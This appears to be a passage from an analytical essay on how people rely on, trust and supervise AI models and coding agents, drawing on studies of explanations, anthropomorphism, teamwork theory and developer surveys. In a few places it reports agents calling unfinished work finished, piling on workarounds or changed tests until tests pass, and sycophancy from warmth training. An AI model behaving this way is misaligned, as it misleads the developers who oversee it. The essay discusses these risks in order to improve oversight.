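The second study measured reliance. Its 604 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included both the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that the authorities had completely banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 percent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 percent after the machine video and 75.8 percent without a video. These differences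 were not statistically significant.

The one effect of the machine video was that its viewers agreed with fewer of the self-contradictory answers, 57 percent compared with 62 percent for all participants. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. That seems plausible, but their experiment can't show that this made people's reliance more appropriate, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is usually a better sign that something is wrong.

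Humanlike wording in ordinary articles about AI makes even less difference to opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 American adults several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read humanlike wording, such as that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the others read plainer versions, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared 13 measures of opinion, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. On 12 of them the evidence favored no effect of wording, and on the other it was inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views did change, so one reading session was enough to change opinions.

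Hou and colleagues didn't measure reliance, and they acknowledge that years of such language might have an effect that one session doesn't. Even so, the two experiments together make it hard to argue that a few mental words make people rely on models much more. Such words may still affect what people say about a model. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports the result in its title, based on people who used the same chatbot with different beliefs about it. But perceived trustworthiness is another measure that can differ from behavior.

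### Explanations

A model's own output, most commonly its explanations, can also affect reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers chose people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

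Each participant saw one of five things: the answer alone, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates on the way to an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
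|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The table doesn't support this very well. By their measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should do. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about four points. Each group had just 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. The same caution applies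 to showing people arguments for and against an answer, but that approach had the best result on wrong answers and is worth testing on a larger group.

Other evidence supports the worry. Palod and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

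People are also poor judges of which explanations show how an AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand this. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answer existed, so they couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached it.

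A coding agent's closing summary is usually a one-sided argument for its own changes. The developer could ask a fresh session to list the ways the migration might lose data, then try those cases on the test database. Even if the list doesn't improve her judgment of the summary, the tests may find a mistake.

### Confidence and warmth

Confident wording is a poor guide to which answers are right. Palod and colleagues cite Steyvers and others, who found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. They also cite Xiong and others, who found that models were often overconfident when they stated their confidence.

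Better confidence scores might not solve the problem either. In an experiment that Palod and colleagues also describe, Zhang and others showed people confidence scores from an earlier kind of AI system. The scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Among answers with the same score, people couldn't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The developer with 100 files would have the same difficulty if every report were marked "80 percent confident".

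Most of the evidence on human-like style comes from machines other than language models. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although these did not affect how well it drove. In another, people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes. But another study they cite found that human-likeness affected reported trust more than behavior, which fits Colombatto and colleagues' own results. Responses may also vary with age. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied whether a simulated model called itself "I" or "The system" and whether it spoke aloud. They reported differences between generations, with the youngest adults standing out.

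Palod and colleagues cite research suggesting that training models to give warm and satisfying responses can also make them more sycophantic and less accurate. If so, people could rely more on a friendlier agent even though it is less reliable.

### When do people question an answer?

Participants in these experiments were asked to judge each answer, but in ordinary use people can carry on without doing so. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. A language model sorted those responses by whether the user checked the answer ("Are you sure?"), challenged it by offering a correction, or accepted it by moving on.

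They checked or challenged 28.7 percent of these answers. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was only 10 percent higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was only 4 percent higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain wording went with more checking but less challenging. Perhaps a technical user who reads "this may depend on your version" asks a question instead of arguing. These are correlations, however, and models may express uncertainty mainly in answers that people would have checked anyway.

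Users also had little to check the answers against. Almost 32 percent of them appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. The software that counted these appeals flagged some by mistake, but even after a correction for this, appeals outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so nobody can say how much of the acceptance was appropriate. They also saw only the conversations, so a developer who ran the tests, saw them pass and asked for the next change would count as having accepted the answer without checking it. For programming, the 28.7 percent figure may therefore be much too low. Some of the checks they did count were weak, because asking a model whether it is sure mostly produces more text from the same source.

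### Do mental words mislead people or help them?

People who think mental vocabulary misleads users can cite the companion video, which led viewers to attribute more thoughts and emotions to models after less than five minutes. There is much weaker evidence that such beliefs lead to excessive reliance. The video didn't change overall reliance, and people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT didn't tend to take more of its advice. These experiments didn't measure other possible harms, such as emotional dependence.

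Dennett defended mental vocabulary on the grounds that it helps people predict what a system will do. None of these experiments tested that directly, since nobody asked participants to predict a model's next answer or mistake. Colombatto and colleagues came closest, and found almost no relationship between how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was and how accurate its advice had been. But participants had no list of correct answers to compare the advice with, so its accuracy was hard to judge. Someone who works with the same agent every day and sees its scripts fail has far more evidence to judge it by.

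I think the argument is wrong to treat all mental words alike. There is little evidence that attributing feelings to an agent makes people check its work less, even if "It's happy with the new schema" sounds silly. "It knows our schema" sounds more sensible, but it attributes intelligence, and such attributions were associated with taking advice. It also resembles an ordinary claim about competence, so people can easily read too much into it. An agent that knows which columns exist may not know that the newsletter service reads one of them. As with "understands", the developer can keep the word "knows" if she says what it covers.

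It is uncertain how much of this applies to developers. Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded people with a background in computing, and Colombatto and colleagues recruited a cross-section of American adults. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, whereas a developer can often run the code. Their results suggest that being able to verify answers matters. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. These groups were small.

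The findings probably apply best to the parts of a developer's work that she can't easily check. When the agent explains in three fluent paragraphs why nothing else could use `full_name`, she is in much the same position as a high-school graduate reading a solution to an engineering exam.

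## Is a coding agent a teammate or a tool?

By the end of the afternoon, the developer is telling her colleague, "We split the name column today." She would never say "we" about herself and her keyboard. The word carries the expectations people have of a teammate. A teammate who knows that the newsletter reads the old column will mention it before anyone deletes the column, and one who can't finish her part will say so. If the developer can't count on the agent to tell her these things, she has to arrange another way to find them out.

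### What it takes to act together

People scattered around a park might all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. The same people could make the same movements as dancers in a performance, and only then would they be doing something together. John Searle, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, thought the difference was in what they intend, and many other accounts start from the same idea.

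Michael Bratman calls the kind of teamwork he has in mind shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features:

- Mutual responsiveness: each partner adjusts to what the other does and intends.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each partner intends that they do it together.
- Commitment to mutual support: each partner is prepared to help the other, at least in some circumstances.

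Responsiveness isn't enough by itself, since strangers on a crowded sidewalk also adjust to each other to avoid colliding. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out Bratman's later list of conditions, which requires the responsiveness to track the joint activity that each partner intends.

The partners' detailed plans also have to fit together. Two people who both intend to paint a house don't share that intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Each partner also has to intend that the plans match and be ready to change her own if they don't, so a match by luck isn't enough. The partners can still have different reasons. Members of rival parties can pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

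Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman's conditions leave out what the partners owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, she describes Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can demand an explanation and tell him to keep going, which a bystander can't do. José also needs Marta's agreement to drop out. Gilbert explains this by a *joint commitment*, which people make by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together. Neither Marta nor José can cancel theirs alone. The obligations it creates aren't moral, and partners in a wrongful act have them too.

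Some people find it implausible that nobody may withdraw without the others' agreement. Gilbert does allow exceptions when the parties have a special understanding. In one example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along together "as long as that suits them both", so Patty can stop when she likes.

The two accounts disagree about insincere partners. If Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank and José plans to complain about his knee, neither intends to get there. For Gilbert, they still have a collective goal, but on Bratman's account they share no intention, because neither intends to reach the bank. So a critic who says that an agent can't be a teammate because it has no real intentions has an argument on Bratman's account, but on Gilbert's would also need to show that an agent can't be bound to anyone.

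### What engineers ask of a team player

People who design automation for cockpits and command posts needed conditions that they could build toward. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, name four requirements for joint activity:

- A *Basic Compact*, which is an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. It obliges the partners to repair misunderstandings and to give a signal before they drop out.
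- Mutual predictability, since nobody can plan her own part without some idea of what the others will do.
- Mutual directability, which means that partners can change each other's actions as conditions and priorities change.
- Common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share.

Common ground takes work to maintain. During an Army exercise that researchers observed, someone entered a critical event on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to make sure.

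Automation can break the Compact even while it is doing its task. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the pilots suddenly have to take over a plane they didn't know was in trouble. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must let users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and redirect it easily.

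Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They imagined that future agents might become teammates the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing nuance.

### Checking the agent

The table applies the conditions to the schema change. "Imitates" means that the agent produces the words or behavior that normally go with a condition, but these don't provide the assurance they would from a person.

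| Condition | In the schema change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual responsiveness | The agent rewrites its script when the developer objects. It can't respond to a decision she makes in a meeting until someone puts it into the context | Meets it within a session |
| Plans that fit together | She means to keep the old column for a week. The agent will change its plan if she says so, but may not find the conflict by itself | Partly meets it |
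| Commitment to the activity | The agent works until the tests pass, but one message asking for something else can end the task | Imitates it |
| Mutual support | The agent helps when she asks. It has no sign that she is stuck unless she types one | Partly meets it |
| Obligations to each other | The agent can apologize for a broken promise but can't make up for it, and she owes it nothing | Lacks it |
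| Basic Compact | The agent may write that it will report any problem, then stop partway and describe the work as finished | Imitates it |
| Predictability | Its routine edits are easy to predict. Two runs on the nightly report may go differently | Partly meets it |
| Directability | She can stop it, redirect it, or require her approval before any command that deletes data | Meets it, in one direction |
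| Common ground | The agent has the files and messages in its context, but can lose some when the software shortens it | Partly meets it |

One developer surveyed for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) complained of several of these failures: lost context, agents that stop with only part of the structure built, and agents that ask questions they could have answered from the project's files. Lost context damages common ground. Stopping early without a clear signal is the kind of breakdown the Basic Compact is meant to prevent. Needless questions add to the work of coordination, which Klein and colleagues say every team member must help to keep down.

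The agent does best on directability. Klein and colleagues recommended setting policies for what automation may do and letting people change them while it runs. A rule that deletions need approval is one such policy. But they asked for *mutual* directability, and the developer can ignore the agent when it asks her to run a command or check a file.

Like the brigade commander, she can't assume that the common ground is still there. After a long session, she can't tell from the agent's fluent replies whether the fact about the newsletter is still in its context. She can make sure, as he did, for example by repeating the fact before the agent writes a script that drops anything.

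A coding agent can also behave like the autopilot. If it can't get a test to pass, it may add one workaround after another until every test passes. The developer thinks the work succeeded, then finds the tangled code a month later. It would help to give the agent a standing instruction to list every workaround and every changed test, and she can check that list against the record of changes.

Whether the agent is *committed* to the schema change depends on what counts as an intention. On Dennett's view, one could say that the agent intends to split the column and treats the developer's plans as limits on its own plans. That makes a fair case that the agent meets a weak version of Bratman's conditions within one session. The case is weaker than it would be for a person, because when someone mentions another job, a person who intends to finish a migration doesn't usually drop it without saying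 that the database is half changed.

Gilbert's account gives a clearer answer, and it suggests that the agent is not a teammate. If the developer closes her laptop in the middle of the migration, nobody thinks that she needed the agent's agreement. An understanding like Patty and Fred's, on which either may leave at any time, doesn't fit the case, because the agent could then abandon a half-finished migration without fault, and no customer would accept that. If only the developer may leave, the agent must owe her its continued work. But it is hard to find anything that the agent could owe, or any way for her to hold it to an obligation, though she can hold the vendor to a contract.

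So "tool" gets the obligations right. It is less helpful about coordination, because nobody has to keep a hammer informed about the newsletter.

### A fast typist

Some practitioners recommend treating the agent as a tool. In the blog post *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer Edward Yang describes coaching junior developers who asked how to get better at reading code, because agents made them read far more of it than before. He answers that anyone who treats the output as code to read has "already lost the game". He advises a developer who wants to understand every line to treat the agent as "a really fast typist" that carries out her will, rather than as an autonomous teammate. She should make it justify whatever looks odd and redo whatever isn't to her taste. He says nobody complains about having to read code they have just written, and the more she steers the agent, the closer she comes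 to having written the code herself.

He also recommends that beginners spend some time approving each edit by hand. He thinks modern agents generally work better when their edits go through automatically, but that reading the edits one at a time gives beginners a sense of what the models do.

This is good advice for the migration script, which is short and dangerous, but it leaves out much of what the agent does. If the developer doesn't say where to split "María García López", the agent will decide, which a typist wouldn't do. Steering also works only where she knows what she wants. If she had forgotten that the nightly report existed, she couldn't have dictated its repair, but an agent with some freedom to follow the data might have found the report. Yang's advice is for people who want a line-by-line understanding, and not everyone does. One respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues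 said, much like Yang, that the agent types up what the respondent thinks. Another dreamed of "0% collab 100% divide", with the agent doing the job alone.

Ververs and colleagues write that "Agents are tools" and reject the notion of AI autonomy as a dead end. They still recommend "collaboration" as the more useful idea for teams, and see no contradiction because they use human terms for convenience and take no philosophical position. For them, the main engineering problem is whether the agent interprets the developer's request as she meant it and whether she understands what the resulting code will do. This is close to what Klein and colleagues call common ground, and a developer can work on it without deciding whether the agent is a partner.

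### How developers divide the roles

In the first part of their research, Ververs and colleagues studied four experienced programmers who adopted coding agents early: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. They analyzed what the four had written about their work in 2025, along with a recorded coding session. The programmers set the goals, chose the architecture, decided what the agent should see and judged the results. Agents traced how code worked, built prototypes, wrote code and ran tests. The agents may have done most of the work, but only in a supporting role. All four programmers held themselves fully responsible for the outcome, though they described this differently. For Willison, it meant delivering code he had proven to work, while Steinberger looked after the architecture and checked the code selectively.

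The researchers then turned these findings into a survey, which ran from August 4 to September 15, 2026. After they removed incomplete and careless responses, 242 people remained, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 counted as non-users. Respondents said who should do each of 19 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) through 3 (both about equally) to 5 (the agent alone). These are the average answers for seven of them:

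| Kind of work | Agent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| Splitting work into pieces that a person can review | 3.21 | 2.35 |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 3.72 | 2.41 |
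| Throwaway prototypes | 4.17 | 2.92 |

The order is much the same as in 2025, but the agent's share has grown. The four early adopters judged which information mattered and split up the work themselves, while users in 2026 share both of these jobs with the agent. Ververs and colleagues attribute this to recent agents' better planning and handling of context. Users and non-users still overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, which fits a tool, or a very junior teammate, better than an equal partner.

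The answers also varied with the task. About a third of users preferred to work through a familiar, easily checked change with the agent, and most of the others would hand it over and inspect the result. For an unfamiliar part of the system where mistakes wouldn't be obvious, 78 percent wanted to work through the task with the agent. Replacing `full_name` in ordinary code is like the first task, and the nightly report is like the second.

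To find out what people mean by collaboration, the researchers analyzed 154 written answers and found three notions:

- Most people think in terms of separate steps. They hand over some, keep some, and share others for a reason, such as learning an unfamiliar codebase. The most common way of sharing a step is to question the agent about its work.
- In 14 of the answers, people stated a personal preference without giving an engineering reason for it. One wants to remain a craftsman, while another, after almost 30 years of coding, never wants to write a line again.
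- Some people mean the whole process, with a plan made together, code written by the agent, and a review by the person. They may count a step that the agent does alone as part of the collaboration.

Two coworkers could therefore agree that they "collaborate with the agent" and still expect quite different things of each other. Ververs and colleagues expect this to cause friction in teams.

The survey also asked about *togetherness*, a term from research on pair programming, in which two people write code side by side. Togetherness is high when each partner understands what the other has grasped about the product, the goal and the process. Among agent users who had reached at least moderate togetherness with both a person and an agent, about as many had reached a higher level with an agent as with a person. Those who reached a higher level with a person tended to have more pair programming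 experience. However, only the developers could fill in the questionnaire, so these ratings show how well they felt understood, and the agents may have missed more than the developers noticed.

Ververs and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and say their sample represents no particular population. Of the 196 people who named a country, 63 percent worked in Germany. Their answers were very similar to those from elsewhere, which suggests that location made little difference. But both groups were recruited through the same channels, so both could be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the sample included many power users. The questions also asked who *should* do each kind of work, and people don't always work as they think they should. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 did much of the sorting of the written answers under human direction and sometimes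 mislabeled them, so the three notions are more reliable than any count of how common they are.

Heavier users scored higher on the survey's index of trust, with a correlation of 0.58. The researchers interpret this as people learning to trust their tools through use. A survey taken once can't show that, because people who trust agents more may use them more. The index is also broad, since only one of its four questions mentions trust. The others concern productivity, hype, and willingness to hand over more work.

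### Do people and AI do better together?

Talk of teamwork suggests that the pair will do better than either partner could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether it does. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, before coding agents were in common use, so they are history as far as the technology goes. The researchers put all the results on one scale:

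g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / typical spread of scores

People working with AI did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So AI usually helped the person, but on average, using only the stronger of the two would have worked better than combining them.

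People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), but better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that AI does well, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

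The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both partners (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the person made the results worse (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

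A schema change involves both kinds of task. Writing the migration is creative work, while deciding whether to believe the agent's changes to each file are safe is a series of choices. If the agent is better than the developer at tracing data through code, her corrections to those choices may do harm. She is still the better judge of things it has no access to, such as which other teams read the database. One option is to divide the work so that each partner does only the parts it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their results (g = 0.22) were too uncertain to show whether it works.

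The design of the experiments may partly explain the poor results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Without it, people have little chance of learning when to overrule the AI.

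With feedback, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the AI is. That fits what is known about learning, but the figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies could explain the pattern.

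Programmers get more feedback than most of these participants did. If the agent breaks the nightly report, the accountant will complain by morning, but if it splits a family name wrongly, months may pass before anyone complains.

Ververs and colleagues cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25 percent of organizations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30 percent that it had fallen. These figures compare each organization with its own past, not with how the agents would have done alone.

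Berger and colleagues point out that combining human and AI judgments reliably improves results when the judgments are independent and a statistical rule combines them. The developer could use this to find which files depend on `full_name`. She would write her own list before looking at the agent's, then check every file that appears on either. If she alone would miss 30 percent of the affected files and the agent 20 percent, and their misses were unrelated, the combined list would miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Their misses will probably overlap more than that, because a file that spells out the column's name is easy for both to find and the nightly report is hard for both. She can reduce the overlap by asking the agent to follow the data through the code while she asks the accountant and the newsletter team what they use.

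## What do developers hand to agents, and what do they check?

A developer reads every line of an agent's migration scripts. The agent also stops every few minutes for permission to run a command or open a file, and she has begun to approve these requests without reading them. Many developers seem to divide their attention this way. Whether this makes sense depends on which problems each kind of check can catch.

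### What people leave to the agent

People mostly tell an agent what they want and let it work out how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

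Small execution decisions can matter a lot. For example, a customer would notice where the code splits the name "María García López".

People who know more about a task hand over more of it at once. Each prompt led to about five agent actions when the person seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when they seemed to be an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the job, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 percent of the time for intermediate users and above. Claude assessed both the expertise and the success, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

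In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents chose to work without an agent when doing the job themselves would be quicker or easier (59 percent), or when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill (51 percent).

Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave high autonomy (4 or 5) for testing and documentation, and about a third did so for planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. Knowing who the developer is would therefore help far more in predicting an agent's autonomy than knowing the activity.

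Developers may still consider the job when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. The other 70 percent of the variation includes measurement error, but also cases in which one person lets an agent work freely on tests and checks its documentation closely, while another does the opposite. The categories are also broad, with "testing" covering both a quick check of a web page and a trial run of a script that deletes data. Still, if people matched autonomy to the stakes and agreed on which activities are risky, the activity should explain more than 2 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice, and that setting permissions for a whole session or project, as many agents do, encourages this.

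The developers Ververs and colleagues surveyed wanted to treat familiar and unfamiliar work differently, but they were describing how work should go. Wu and colleagues asked what people actually allow agents to do.

### Reading code and approving actions

A developer reviewing code examines something that already exists. She can reread a migration script, compare it with the old version and reject it before it changes the database. To decide whether to approve an agent's action, she has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work.

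Those effects may not be visible in the code. Suppose the agent asks to try the finished script on the test database, but a settings file points to the live one. Although the script is correct and she has read every line, running it there still drops the column that the newsletter reads. An agent that opens a file of passwords or installs a package from the internet can also do harm that no review of its code would reveal.

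Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. These are the shares who often did so for at least one type:

| Group | Often approve some type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 61% |
| Review less of the code, or less carefully | 67% |
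| Know of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents | 70% |
| Know of none | 43% |

People who read code carefully were therefore nearly as likely as anyone else to approve actions without close review. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but with only about 100 people in each group, a moderate real difference is also possible. The habit of inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, did seem to carry over. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production databases. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

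The 61 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because it includes people who read every request to delete data but let the agent look things up online without close review. Only 21 percent of respondents often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36 percent often let it use the internet and connected tools that way. Wu and colleagues accept that quickly approving a familiar or harmless action can be reasonable. They didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance in the agent's settings.

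The respondents also don't represent developers in general. The researchers recruited 124 of them through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Almost two-thirds of those who named a country lived in the United States. All were current users, so the survey missed people who had tried agents and given up. It offered $6 and drew 583 submissions. The researchers threw out 251 because people had finished too quickly, which probably removed many careless or fake answers and perhaps some honest ones. The main results went in the same direction in both groups of recruits.

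### Complacency, or watching instead of approving?

The table shows that people who know about the dangers read requests less closely. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types. Those who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with extra safeguards. This looks like complacency, a familiar problem with repeated warnings.

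Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a kinder explanation, based on records of how people use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

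Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The number of steps gives people a reason to change. According to Anthropic's later report, a typical session has about four turns of around 10 actions each, so someone who approved every action could face about 40 requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed.

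Other explanations also fit the records. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding a setting they already wanted. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The two rates are also averages, so some users might approve everything while others do most of the interrupting. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the product.

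Watching an agent and approving its actions catch different mistakes. If the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the nightly report around a wrong assumption, a developer who is watching has time to stop it, but if it drops a column, the column is gone before she can intervene. People's reasons for stepping in suggest that watching mostly catches misunderstandings like the first. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's records, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

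The kinder explanation is convincing for work that goes wrong slowly. For commands with instant effects, nobody has shown that watching can replace approval, and the behavior of people who know the risks is worrying.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66 percent asked for more reliable work. But 59 percent asked for at least one of three other things, which the researchers named after one respondent's phrase:

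- A *bounded* agent works within limits, for example without access to the live database (34 percent).
- An *observable* agent shows what it is doing and why, perhaps in a log that people can review (35 percent).
- A *reversible* agent works in such a way that people can contain or undo its mistakes (19 percent).

These answers make sense because approving requests and watching the agent both have limits. If the agent can't reach the live database, it matters much less whether the developer read the request. But people don't always use the tools they already have, and only 20 percent of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

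### The work of supervising

Supervising agents involves more than approving and reviewing. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's model of how people oversee automatic systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, a supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns for next time.

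Their revised version has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets. In the schema change, the developer plans the migration with the agent, watches it start, and answers her mail while it works. She reviews the script, tells the agent to copy the names before deleting anything, and corrects one line herself. Finally, she adds the rule about the newsletter to the project's instruction file, which counts as an asset. She may repeat some of these stages several times.

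Sheridan's supervisor teaches the machine by giving it instructions before it starts, but in the new framework the developer teaches the agent after reviewing how it interpreted the task. This order suits agents that choose how to do a job, because a developer can't correct a wrong assumption until it shows. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before the participants drew their own, which may have made the diagrams more alike.

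Park and colleagues then applied the framework to Reddit discussions. Developers there tried to reduce the work by planning more, having other agents do some of the checking, and writing down guidance they kept repeating. When another agent does the checking, developers have to decide whether to trust that agent.

Supervising agents can be tiring even when they save time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

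### More use, less trust

More than 49,000 people answered the 2025 edition of the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust*, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 to 84 percent, while the share who trusted their accuracy fell from 40 to 29 percent. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also gives a trust figure of 33 percent from the same survey, with 46 percent distrusting the tools and only 3 percent trusting them highly.

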